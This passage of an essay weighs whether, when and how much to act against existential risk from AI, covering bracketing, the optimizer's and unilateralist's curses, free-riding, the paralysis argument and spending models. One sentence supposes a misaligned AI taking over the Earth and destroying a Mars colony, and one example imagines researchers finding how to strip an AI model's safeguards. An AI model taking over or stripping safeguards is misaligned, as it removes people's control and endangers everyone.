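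Vinding's measure can therefore favour action where maximality gives no answer. But the result depends on exactly where her range ends. If she lowers the bottom of the range to −4,000, the midpoint falls to −400 and the measure favours inaction, to degree 0.11. According to Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton's main objection was that the edges of a representor are hopelessly fuzzy, so a person may be unable to say whether an action is preferable even to some degree. Someone who couldn't choose between 0.4 and 0.5 as a single probability will probably also struggle to say whether her range ends at 0.6 or 0.65.

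### Setting aside what nobody can judge

In 2025, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed a different approach called bracketing, in which people base decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about and set the rest aside. A donor who has no idea how bednets will affect the 25th century, but knows that they protect children from malaria now, has a reason to buy them.

There are two main ways to do this. The top-down version bases the choice on the largest group of people for whom the total effect is clear. The bottom-up version considers people one at a time, leaves out everyone for whom the effect is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. The other essay that shared second place, published under the name Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. On this view, if one person has a complaint against an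 action and nobody else has a clear complaint either way, that person's complaint should decide.

So far, bracketing has mostly been used to argue for helping people in the near term, and DiGiovanni agrees that those who accept it should arguably prioritize such causes. For existential risk from AI, the result depends on which effects are unclear. A donor may be clueless about the next million years and still think that a safety project makes people now alive less likely to die. She can then bracket the far future and fund the project. If she is also clueless about whether the project makes living people safer, she brackets those effects too and buys the bednets.

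The judges doubted that bracketing would be so easy to apply. DiGiovanni pointed out that a donation for bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, even when each person is considered individually. The bottom-up version would therefore have to count them and might again give no answer. Mogensen raised the question of who counts as the same person. If "Twiggy" names whoever would be badly off under one choice and well off under the other, you can always find somebody with a complaint by describing people in a suitable way. Defenders of bracketing need a rule for which descriptions count before they can say whose interests are clear enough to act on.

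## Reasons to hold back when one's own estimate favours acting

Even if a donor's best estimate favours taking a step to reduce AI risk, she might do better to hold back, because her estimate is probably too high, because other people have considered the same step and rejected it, or because the step may be wrong whatever it achieves. Inaction here means not taking that step.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

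Suppose the donor compares thirty projects, none of which would achieve anything. She can't see this, and her estimates of their value contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 on some scale, as likely to be too low as too high. She picks the project with the highest estimate, which will be about 2 on average, and gets 0. With three projects, the highest estimate would average 0.85, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if none of their estimates is biased.

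The optimizer's curse inflates the estimated value of acting but not that of doing nothing. If each project costs 0.5, the donor should keep her money, but she will almost always find a project with an estimate above 0.5. Relying on informal judgement doesn't avoid the problem. As *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out, a donor who weighs up charities informally is also uncertain, possibly biased and looking for the best one.

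Smith and Winkler's remedy is for the donor to start from a prior, which is what she would have expected of such a project before estimating its value, and move towards her estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the less far she should move. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the same remedy for donors in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scores only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

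For charities, he takes the average of the prior and the estimate, weighting each by one over the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and she estimates that a project is worth 1,000, with an error whose standard deviation is 10. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 0.01, so the corrected value is

(1 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (1 + 0.01) ≈ 9.9.

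She should expect about 1% of what she calculated. If the error had a standard deviation of 1,000, she should expect only 0.001.

Karnofsky uses the same formula to refuse Pascal's mugger. If the error is as large as the claimed value X, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows, so a threat to 100 people should carry less weight than a threat to one. He had also met many people who thought charities working against human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. By his formula, the right discount for such a claim can be much larger than 99.99%, a discount that a donor may already consider cautious.

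These results depend heavily on the bell-shaped prior. In the example with an error of 10, an estimate of 1,000 is almost 100 standard deviations above the average estimate the donor should have expected. If she gets one, she has good reason to doubt the prior. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments on Karnofsky's article. He thought a normal or log-normal distribution was wrong for Pascal's mugging, and he noted that some health programmes have almost unlimited value per dollar because they nearly pay for themselves. If a few projects really are thousands of times better than the rest, the donor should trust a very high estimate more than Karnofsky's formula allows.

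Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread matters. He started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that only 5% of charities of that kind do better. A typical one then saves a life for about $4,500 if the costs of the middle 95% span four orders of magnitude, but for about $260 if they span only one.

Even a severe correction isn't enough to make doing nothing the best choice, because 9.9 and 0.001 are both above zero. If the prior is centred on zero, a positive estimate stays positive after the correction. Doing nothing is best only if the donor also has a cost to subtract or a prior centred below zero.

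Suppose someone estimates that a campaign lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 in a million, with an error of the same size, and her prior for campaigns has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in a million. Combining the estimate with her prior reduces it to 0.19 in a million. If the campaign would also damage her credibility, which could later have lowered the risk by 0.5 in a million, she shouldn't run it, even though her original estimate was ten times that loss. But she should correct her estimate of the loss in the same way, since it may be just as rough.

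If there were no reputational cost, but she had reason to think such campaigns raise the risk by 0.5 in a million on average, the corrected effect would be −0.29 in a million. A negative prior like this makes sense where most interference does damage, as with Vassend's computer. Karnofsky's scepticism was milder. In his experience, closer study of a charity usually showed that the first estimate was too optimistic, which is a reason to expect less good, but not to expect harm.

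GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* recommends that people hesitate more when they are less certain of the reasoning behind an action, even if the stated probability is the same. That would count against much work on AI risk, which rests on long chains of speculative reasoning. Ord's comment suggests a limit, because he distinguished the rule of choosing the highest expected value from the question of how to calculate it. A donor who lowers her estimate because the reasoning is uncertain, and then also hesitates for that reason, counts the uncertainty twice.

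### When any one person can act

Other people's decisions are also evidence about whether to act. Suppose ten researchers each discover how to remove the safeguards from a widely used AI model. Publishing the method would push developers to fix the weakness but also help criminals. All ten care only about the common good, and each will publish if she thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. Once one publishes, everyone has the method.

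Suppose that the true value of publishing is −1, and that ten researchers each estimate it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each researcher wrongly judges publication to be good if her error is above 1, which has a probability of 16%. The probability that all ten judge correctly is 18%, so the probability that at least one publishes is 82%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else there valued the item less. Something similar can happen with the ten researchers even if none of them is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

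Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he had come to think that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that he was wrong to speak. They are surer that Thomas Austin was wrong to bring a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

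Of the three kinds of remedy they suggest, one is for the people involved to share their information and reasoning, although this may be impractical, or dangerous if the information is itself the hazard. Another is for each person to correct for the curse separately by asking what the action would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group, because only then does her decision change the outcome. In a version of the model where the true values of possible actions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, two people should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1.

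The members of a group can also leave the decision to a law, a vote or one person. Each member may still believe that the group is wrong, as long as she doesn't act on that belief ("comply in action, defy in thought"). In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

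Here is how some of these remedies would work for the ten researchers:

| How the researchers decide | Chance that the method comes out |
|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 82% |
| Each publishes only if her estimate is above 1 | 21% |
| The tallest decides for everyone | 16% |
| They publish if at least six are in favour | 0.2% |
| They publish if the average of their estimates is positive | 0.08% |

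The extra caution does little harm when many people could act. If publishing were worth +1 instead, and each researcher still required an estimate above 1, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of them would publish.

The unilateralist's curse is a weaker reason for restraint if the ten researchers have all read the same papers, because the nine refusals are then not independent pieces of evidence. It is weaker still if the other nine never considered publishing. It also doesn't apply directly to ordinary donations. Each of ten donors to AI safety research adds a little to the total effect, so the most optimistic donor doesn't decide the outcome for the rest.

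The opposite failure occurs when any one party can block a good action. Suppose a treaty on AI is worth +1 but needs all ten states to ratify it, and their governments make the same kind of errors as the researchers. Each government has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the treaty harmful, so there is an 82% chance that at least one refuses and the treaty fails. Bostrom and colleagues see the veto in the United Nations Security Council as a frequent source of such failures, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests. The principle that restrains the lone researcher therefore also implies that a government that doubts the treaty should be slower to refuse when the others want to ratify it.

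Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit their principle might not have improved history overall. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also suggest that scholars used to be too deferential, so the curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, a person deciding whether to hold back also needs to know whether people in her position already act too rarely.

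### When everyone leaves it to others

Governments usually care more about their own citizens than about foreigners, and this can produce too little action. Suppose there are 100 countries with 80 million people each. A national AI safety programme would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million, and for the same money the country could save 500 of its own citizens in other ways. The programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, but only 80 of them are in the country that pays for it. The table shows one country's result, counted in its own citizens' lives:

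| | No other country acts | All 99 others act |
|---|---|---|
| It runs the programme | −420 | 7,500 |
| It does nothing | 0 | 7,920 |

Each country is 420 lives better off doing nothing, whatever the others do. Every government that counts only its own citizens will therefore do nothing, and each country ends up with 0 when it could have had 7,500. Economists call this free-riding. Better information wouldn't solve the problem, because no government is mistaken about the programme. A binding agreement could solve it by making each country's programme conditional on the others', but if every country has to sign, any one of them can block the agreement.

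Whether a government has reason to free-ride depends on how much it cares about foreigners and on the size of its population. If the government gave a foreigner's life 6% of the weight of a citizen's, the programme would be worth 80 + 0.06 × 7,920, or about 555 lives, which is more than the 500 it costs. A country of 600 million people would save 600 of its own citizens, so it would have reason to act alone even if it gave foreigners' lives no weight. A donor who cares equally about people everywhere would count all 8,000 lives saved against the cost of 500, so free-riding gives her no reason to hold back.

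### The paralysis argument

Someone whose own estimate favours acting may still think that doing harm counts for more than doing an equal amount of good, as many people who believe in moral constraints do. MacAskill and Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019, published in a philosophy journal in 2021) that this view leads to the absurd conclusion that people should do as little as possible.

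Their argument, like Greaves's example of the old lady, starts from the way small acts change who is later born. If a trip to the supermarket leads other people to conceive different children, those children will grow up and drive too. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Over the centuries, the trip can therefore be expected to cause many deaths and prevent about as many.

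For Greaves, such effects cancelled in expectation, but they no longer cancel if causing harm counts for more than preventing it. Suppose the trip causes 1,000 distant deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The trip's moral balance is then −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000, which the benefit of buying groceries can't outweigh. If the driver had stayed at home, she would only have allowed other people to die and others to survive. Most people who believe in constraints think that allowing a death is less serious than causing one. If she gives equal weight to the deaths and the rescues she allows, the balance of staying at home is zero. She should therefore stay at home and avoid almost every other act too.

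MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to someone offered a dollar to roll a pair of enchanted dice. A low result saves a life and a high one kills somebody. They think believers in constraints would have to refuse, despite the chance of saving a life. They consider such paralysis absurd and use that as evidence against the moral assumptions that lead to it.

One reply from believers in constraints is that people needn't consider effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that improbable effects can't all be negligible. You might ignore a tiny chance that pressing a button would kill one person, but you should reconsider if you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million.

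The distant deaths also come about through other people's choices, so perhaps the driver doesn't cause them. In reply, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator chooses to use them, yet the trader still has a part in the harm. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that people may blame an arms trader, but they don't blame everyone in the supply chains that made a murder possible, so they must be using a narrower idea of causing harm than the paralysis argument needs. This seems right about ordinary blame, but it doesn't settle when publishing AI research counts as causing the harm that others do with it.

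A third reply is that the trip to the supermarket makes nobody worse off in expectation, since it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an automated ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would still be wrong. Their answer depends on that intuition, so people who would accept the ambulance can keep their constraints and still make the trip.

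Staying still might also count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who then can't breathe, you can't defend yourself by saying that you merely lay there. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but they aren't entirely confident that the argument supports staying still.

"The Paralysis Argument" favours the reply that matters most for existential risk. The trip to the supermarket has only a small, short-term benefit to set against its distant harms, whereas an attempt to prevent extinction aims at a distant benefit as enormous as those harms. The argument for doing nothing therefore doesn't forbid such attempts. The paper concludes that people who believe in constraints against doing harm can escape paralysis by devoting their lives to improving the long-term future, which most people would find extremely demanding.

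But the exception doesn't cover every attempt. Suppose a campaign lowers the risk by some amount if it works and raises it by the same amount if it backfires, and its organiser counts harm she causes twice as heavily as good she does. The campaign is then worthwhile only if its chance of backfiring is below one third. If that chance is 40%, the campaign lowers the risk on average, but she still should not run it. She shouldn't run the opposite campaign either, because it would backfire 60% of the time. Inaction is best for her whenever the chance of backfiring is between one third and two thirds. Larger stakes don't narrow this range, because they multiply the harm and the good equally. If she counted harm ten times as heavily as good, the range would run from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11.

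### Moral rules and large stakes

Rules against particular acts, such as lying or killing, are less restrictive than a general aversion to causing harm. John Salter relied on such rules when he declined to increase the risk of extinction, and they apply equally to people who want to reduce it. Suppose a researcher could frighten a government into regulating AI by faking a test result. She estimates that this would lower the risk by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

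Even if she judges this plan only by its expected value, she has some reasons to doubt it. She chose it because it looked better than her other plans, so her estimate of its value is probably too high. If other researchers could have faked the same result and didn't, she may be more optimistic about the plan than any of them. And if the government found out, it might ignore honest warnings later, which could increase the risk by more than the lie reduced it. Someone who believes that lying is wrong in itself has a further reason to hold back, which doesn't depend on any of these estimates.

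In 2022 Karnofsky warned the effective altruism movement that trying to maximise any one thing is dangerous. He thought the movement had mostly avoided the danger because its members don't really maximise in practice. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, disagreed with this account, arguing that effective altruism doesn't require maximising and that a maximising attitude had already done it substantial damage. Later that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a major donor to the movement, and after the collapse Karnofsky said that he had become more worried and would now write a less reassuring version of his warning.

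Many people who accept moral rules also think the rules may be broken when enough is at stake. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* describes the view that it is wrong to kill one person to save three, but permissible to kill one to save billions. Suppose the rule against faking results may be broken when a million lives are at stake. If the researcher counts only people now alive, she would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which is too few. If she also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the figure is ten billion, and she may fake the result. She could even fake one that lowered the risk by only one in a billion, since that would still save ten million lives in expectation, so the rule would hardly limit her. To make it a real limit, she could allow herself to break it only when doing so would probably save enough lives, and not when there is just a tiny chance of saving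 a vast number.

The opposite worry is that rules like these can excuse neglect. A person who does nothing about AI tells no lies and kills nobody, so she satisfies every prohibition, even if she could easily have helped. She may also be comfortable doing nothing because harm through inaction feels less serious, a preference that psychologists have measured. But most people who accept such prohibitions also accept some duty to help others, such as a duty to save a drowning child even if it means ruining a suit. The researcher can keep the rule against lying and still publish her genuine results, advise officials honestly or give money to people working on the problem. The rule forces her to do nothing only if every useful step would require a lie.

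## Models of how much to spend and when to act

A donor who can help without breaking any moral rule still has to decide how much to give and when. Economists and philosophers have built models of both decisions, and in some of them the best amount to spend now is zero. Inaction here means spending nothing on existential risk from AI, either permanently or for now.

Spending nothing is best when the first dollar would reduce expected losses by less than a dollar. That reduction is the amount by which the dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the stakes in dollars. The test assumes that each further dollar does less good than the one before. If a project achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size, the first dollar may fail the test even though spending a hundred million dollars would be worth it.

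### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this test to the United States. Jones, a Stanford economist, started from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they decide on safety rules. At that value, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so a $1 billion programme is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that they all die by at least 3 in 10 million.

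In Jones's model, one person stands for the whole population and divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. After ten years, a single danger from AI either kills everyone or passes for good. The risk is 1% if she spends nothing. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) would remove a quarter. Jones counts only people who are already alive. He values each person's remaining life at about 180 years of average consumption, or about 120 after allowing for ten years of ageing and a small discount for delay.

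Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of income, which Jones calls the willingness to pay. He finds that zero spending is best when, approximately,

ξ × T × (willingness to pay) < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and she should spend nothing. The same is true if the initial risk were 0.1%, which gives 0.3.

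| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was optimal in 65% of them, and optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing was optimal in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, that share fell to 13%. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

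However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% gains 0.33% of 120 years of income, or about 0.4 years, so the plan costs about four times what it gains. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mismatch units. The risk reduction comes from ten years of spending, but the model compares its benefit with the loss of only one year's consumption, which makes spending look ten times cheaper than it is.

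With matching units, T drops out of the condition for zero spending. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the person should spend nothing, and a rough calculation suggests that the same holds in most of the simulations. But at an initial risk of 5%, the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. At the original 1% risk, it is between 2% and 3% if the model also counts one future generation. So Jones's conclusion may still be right, but it requires a higher risk than his baseline or some concern for people not yet born.

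Another assumption in the model is that the first dollars spent are hardly more effective than later ones. If a few cheap projects do most of the good, spending nothing can be a mistake even when spending 1% of GDP would be wasteful.

### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate the effect of a package of cheap projects to reduce the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The package includes vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

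Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, partly for what the money could have earned elsewhere, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of that would go to Americans alive in 2025. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

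Their figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, not a measurement. They claim that, across many worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. That would make it nearly 30 times as effective per dollar as spending in Jones's baseline, where spending a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Part of the gap is reasonable, because they choose the cheapest measures against three dangers.

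AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. By the same cautious valuation, that money is well spent if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. To justify refusing, a government would have to believe that the spending would lower the risk by less than that or do harm.

The package is harder to justify for a donor who can spend her money anywhere. Worldwide, it would save about 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. If a health charity can save a life for $2,000, it does 40 times as much good per dollar for people now alive. The $10 billion for AI would match the charity only if that spending alone produced the whole 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. A US government that mainly counts American lives and compares the package with road safety can therefore have good reason to fund it even when a donor who compares it with malaria nets does not.

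Large stakes don't justify unlimited spending. Shulman and Thornley expect the returns on spending to fall steeply, partly because measures overlap. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak that size, and early detection would halve the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25.

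They also think most citizens would stop supporting a government that imposed extreme costs on them for the sake of future generations. They therefore advise people who care about the distant future to ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus any extra measures that citizens are willing to pay for out of moral concern. If each American paid $5 a year, for example, that would raise $1.65 billion annually for refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

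### High risk and the length of the future

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, contrary to what is often supposed, adding future generations may not make the case for spending overwhelming, at least for people who think the risk is high. He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and works through the mathematics in a later paper, *High risk, low reward*.

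Suppose each century of human life has the same value v, and in every century there is the same probability r that humanity goes extinct. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is 4v. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, would raise it to 5v, a gain of v. At a risk of 2%, the same change would raise the value from 49v to 50v, also a gain of v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also makes the future shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

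If an action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when the risk is 20%.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from now, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the cube of that distance, as it might for a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions, the cut is worth about 60v. With the same cubic growth, a 10% cut is worth 75 billion v if the risk is only 0.02% per century, so faster growth makes the assumed level of risk matter more. If value is constant and the risk is 20%, even an action that lowered the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v.

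These results weaken Bostrom's astronomical figures much more than they weaken the case for acting. If a century holds 10 billion lives and the risk is 20%, the stakes are v/r, or 50 billion lives. That is a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶, but more than the 8 billion that made small reductions in risk worthwhile when only living people counted. Thorstad allows that some efforts may be so cost-effective that their benefits to living people justify them.

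### The time of perils

The main reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Many people who think it is high now believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which it will be much safer. Surviving the present century could then lead to an extremely long future. This table from *High risk, low reward* gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period:

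| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Great effort to reduce risk now makes sense only if the perilous period is short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has that chance every day for a year. The first should put great effort into surviving Saturday. The second will almost certainly die within the year and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

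Thorstad doubts three reasons for expecting safety to arrive soon. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would value safety only 20 times as highly as it does now, and for China or India the factor would be less than seven. He thinks this would reduce the risk by far less than is needed.

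Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. In that model consumption creates the danger, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology. Safety research may also create new dangers. For example, the means to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. The model assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

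The last reason is that people will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. A misaligned AI that had taken over the Earth would be very unlikely to leave a colony on Mars alone.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, which matters most for this topic. AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage every other danger. Jones makes a similar assumption, that the danger comes once and then passes. Someone who expects this can accept Thorstad's other objections and still value work on AI enormously, but her case then depends on a forecast about what AI will do. She needn't be confident in that forecast. If she thinks there is a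 10% chance of a perilous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone makes the cut worth 16v. Her conclusion would then depend on a hopeful scenario that she thinks is probably false, much as it can depend on a small chance of success.

### A dollar that saves 10³⁹ lives

A writer on the EA Forum estimated how many lives a dollar would save if preventing extinction secures an astronomical future. He took the median of several published guesses of how much a dollar lowers existential risk, which was 2.17 × 10⁻¹³. He assumed the future would hold between 10²³ and 10⁵⁴ lives, with each power of ten equally likely, which gives a mean of 1.4 × 10⁵². Multiplying the two gives 3.04 × 10³⁹ expected lives saved per dollar.

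He rejected the result because the multiplication assumes that an action which makes extinction less likely makes every surviving future more likely in the same proportion, including the best ones. He expected most of the probability to move to futures only slightly better than extinction. If the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049, extinction before 2050 has been avoided, but almost nothing has changed. Similarly, a pen that vanished from a desk ten minutes ago is probably still in the house, even though it could have travelled 180 million kilometres at the speed of light. He also observed that the measurable effects of charitable projects fade within decades or centuries, and that nobody has measured an effect on extinction risk.

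One reader replied with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who can survive only by making a dangerous week-long journey on a raft. If she survives the week, she will probably live for decades, so making the raft safer adds decades to her expected life. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI is like a single dangerous journey or the first of many, which is the same question as in the debate about the time of perils.

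The donor still has reason to act if only the 8 billion people now alive count, which makes the stakes 42 powers of ten smaller. A risk reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar then saves a life for about $580, less than the health charity's $2,000. But if the guess about what a dollar achieves is four times too high, the health charity is better.

### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

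Malaria nets become a negligible alternative as the stakes grow, but *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, points to alternatives whose value grows too. It argues that people who care about the long-term future should also try to improve it in ways other than preventing a catastrophe.

It measures every action against a baseline in which a person wastes her time or money. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. An action that changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁ has a total effect of

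(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first part comes from changing the risk and the second from changing the quality of the surviving futures. In one example, small terrorist groups will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. With K₀ set at 1, the government's net effect is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so forming it is worse than leaving the risk alone.

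This changes the earlier formula for the gain from acting. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival and a donor could raise the value of the surviving futures by two in a million. That would be worth 1.8 millionths of K, while a project that lowers the risk by one in a million would be worth one millionth of K. She should leave existential risk alone however large the future is, because both values are proportional to K.

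Bostrom has suggested that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If so, there is little to improve except the odds of getting a very good one. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons this might be true. Any decent civilisation might eventually reach the best future. There might be an upper limit on value that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. Or the best use of resources might be so much better than all others that only a future devoted to it would have much value. The paper's most persuasive objection is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If one group uses its share well and another doesn't, the total value can fall anywhere between the extremes, and small changes in how the resources are divided would matter.

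Such changes also have to last. The paper suggests that AI could make them permanent, since a system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups and check that its goals haven't changed. Early decisions about legal rights for digital minds or claims to other star systems might therefore last as long as civilisation does. The paper makes a stronger case that these effects could be large than that anyone could steer them. A donor would have to know which constitution is better and how to promote it, and cluelessness is at least as serious a problem here as it is for reducing risk. Some of the proposals, such as international limits on AI development, would also change existential risk, so a person who adopts them isn't doing nothing about it.

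### The value of waiting

A donor who thinks an attempt is worthwhile may still do better to postpone it. Suppose a campaign for a new AI law gains 10 if conditions favour it, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses 12 if they don't. Starting now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2,

which is better than never campaigning. But suppose she will find out next year whether conditions are favourable. She can then campaign only if they are, and avoid the loss. If a share s of the gain is still available by then, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × s = 6s. That is more than 1.2 whenever s is above 0.2, so she should wait even if the delay would destroy three-quarters of the benefit.

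Waiting does so well here because next year's evidence is perfect. If the evidence were correct only 80% of the time, whether conditions are good or bad, she would sometimes miss a good opportunity and sometimes launch a harmful campaign. If a mistaken campaign still loses the full 12, waiting is worth 4.8s − 0.96, and s has to be above 0.45 for waiting to be the best choice.

| Accuracy of the later evidence | Share of the gain that must survive for waiting to win |
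|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 50% (no information) | waiting never wins |

The value of waiting therefore depends on how fast useful evidence arrives and how fast opportunities disappear. If there is a 20% chance each year that the opportunity for a law closes, s falls below 0.45 after about three and a half years. An answer that is 80% accurate is then worth waiting for if it arrives in two years, but not if it takes five. Some evidence about AI may come too late to use. For example, s is zero if the only convincing proof that a system is dangerous is the disaster it causes.

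Waiting is also worthwhile only if it produces the evidence. A trial of a safety test, or a survey of how officials reacted to an earlier warning, happens only if somebody pays for it. A small study that risks little credibility can be better than either a full campaign or doing nothing, because it gives the donor the information without the possible loss of 12.

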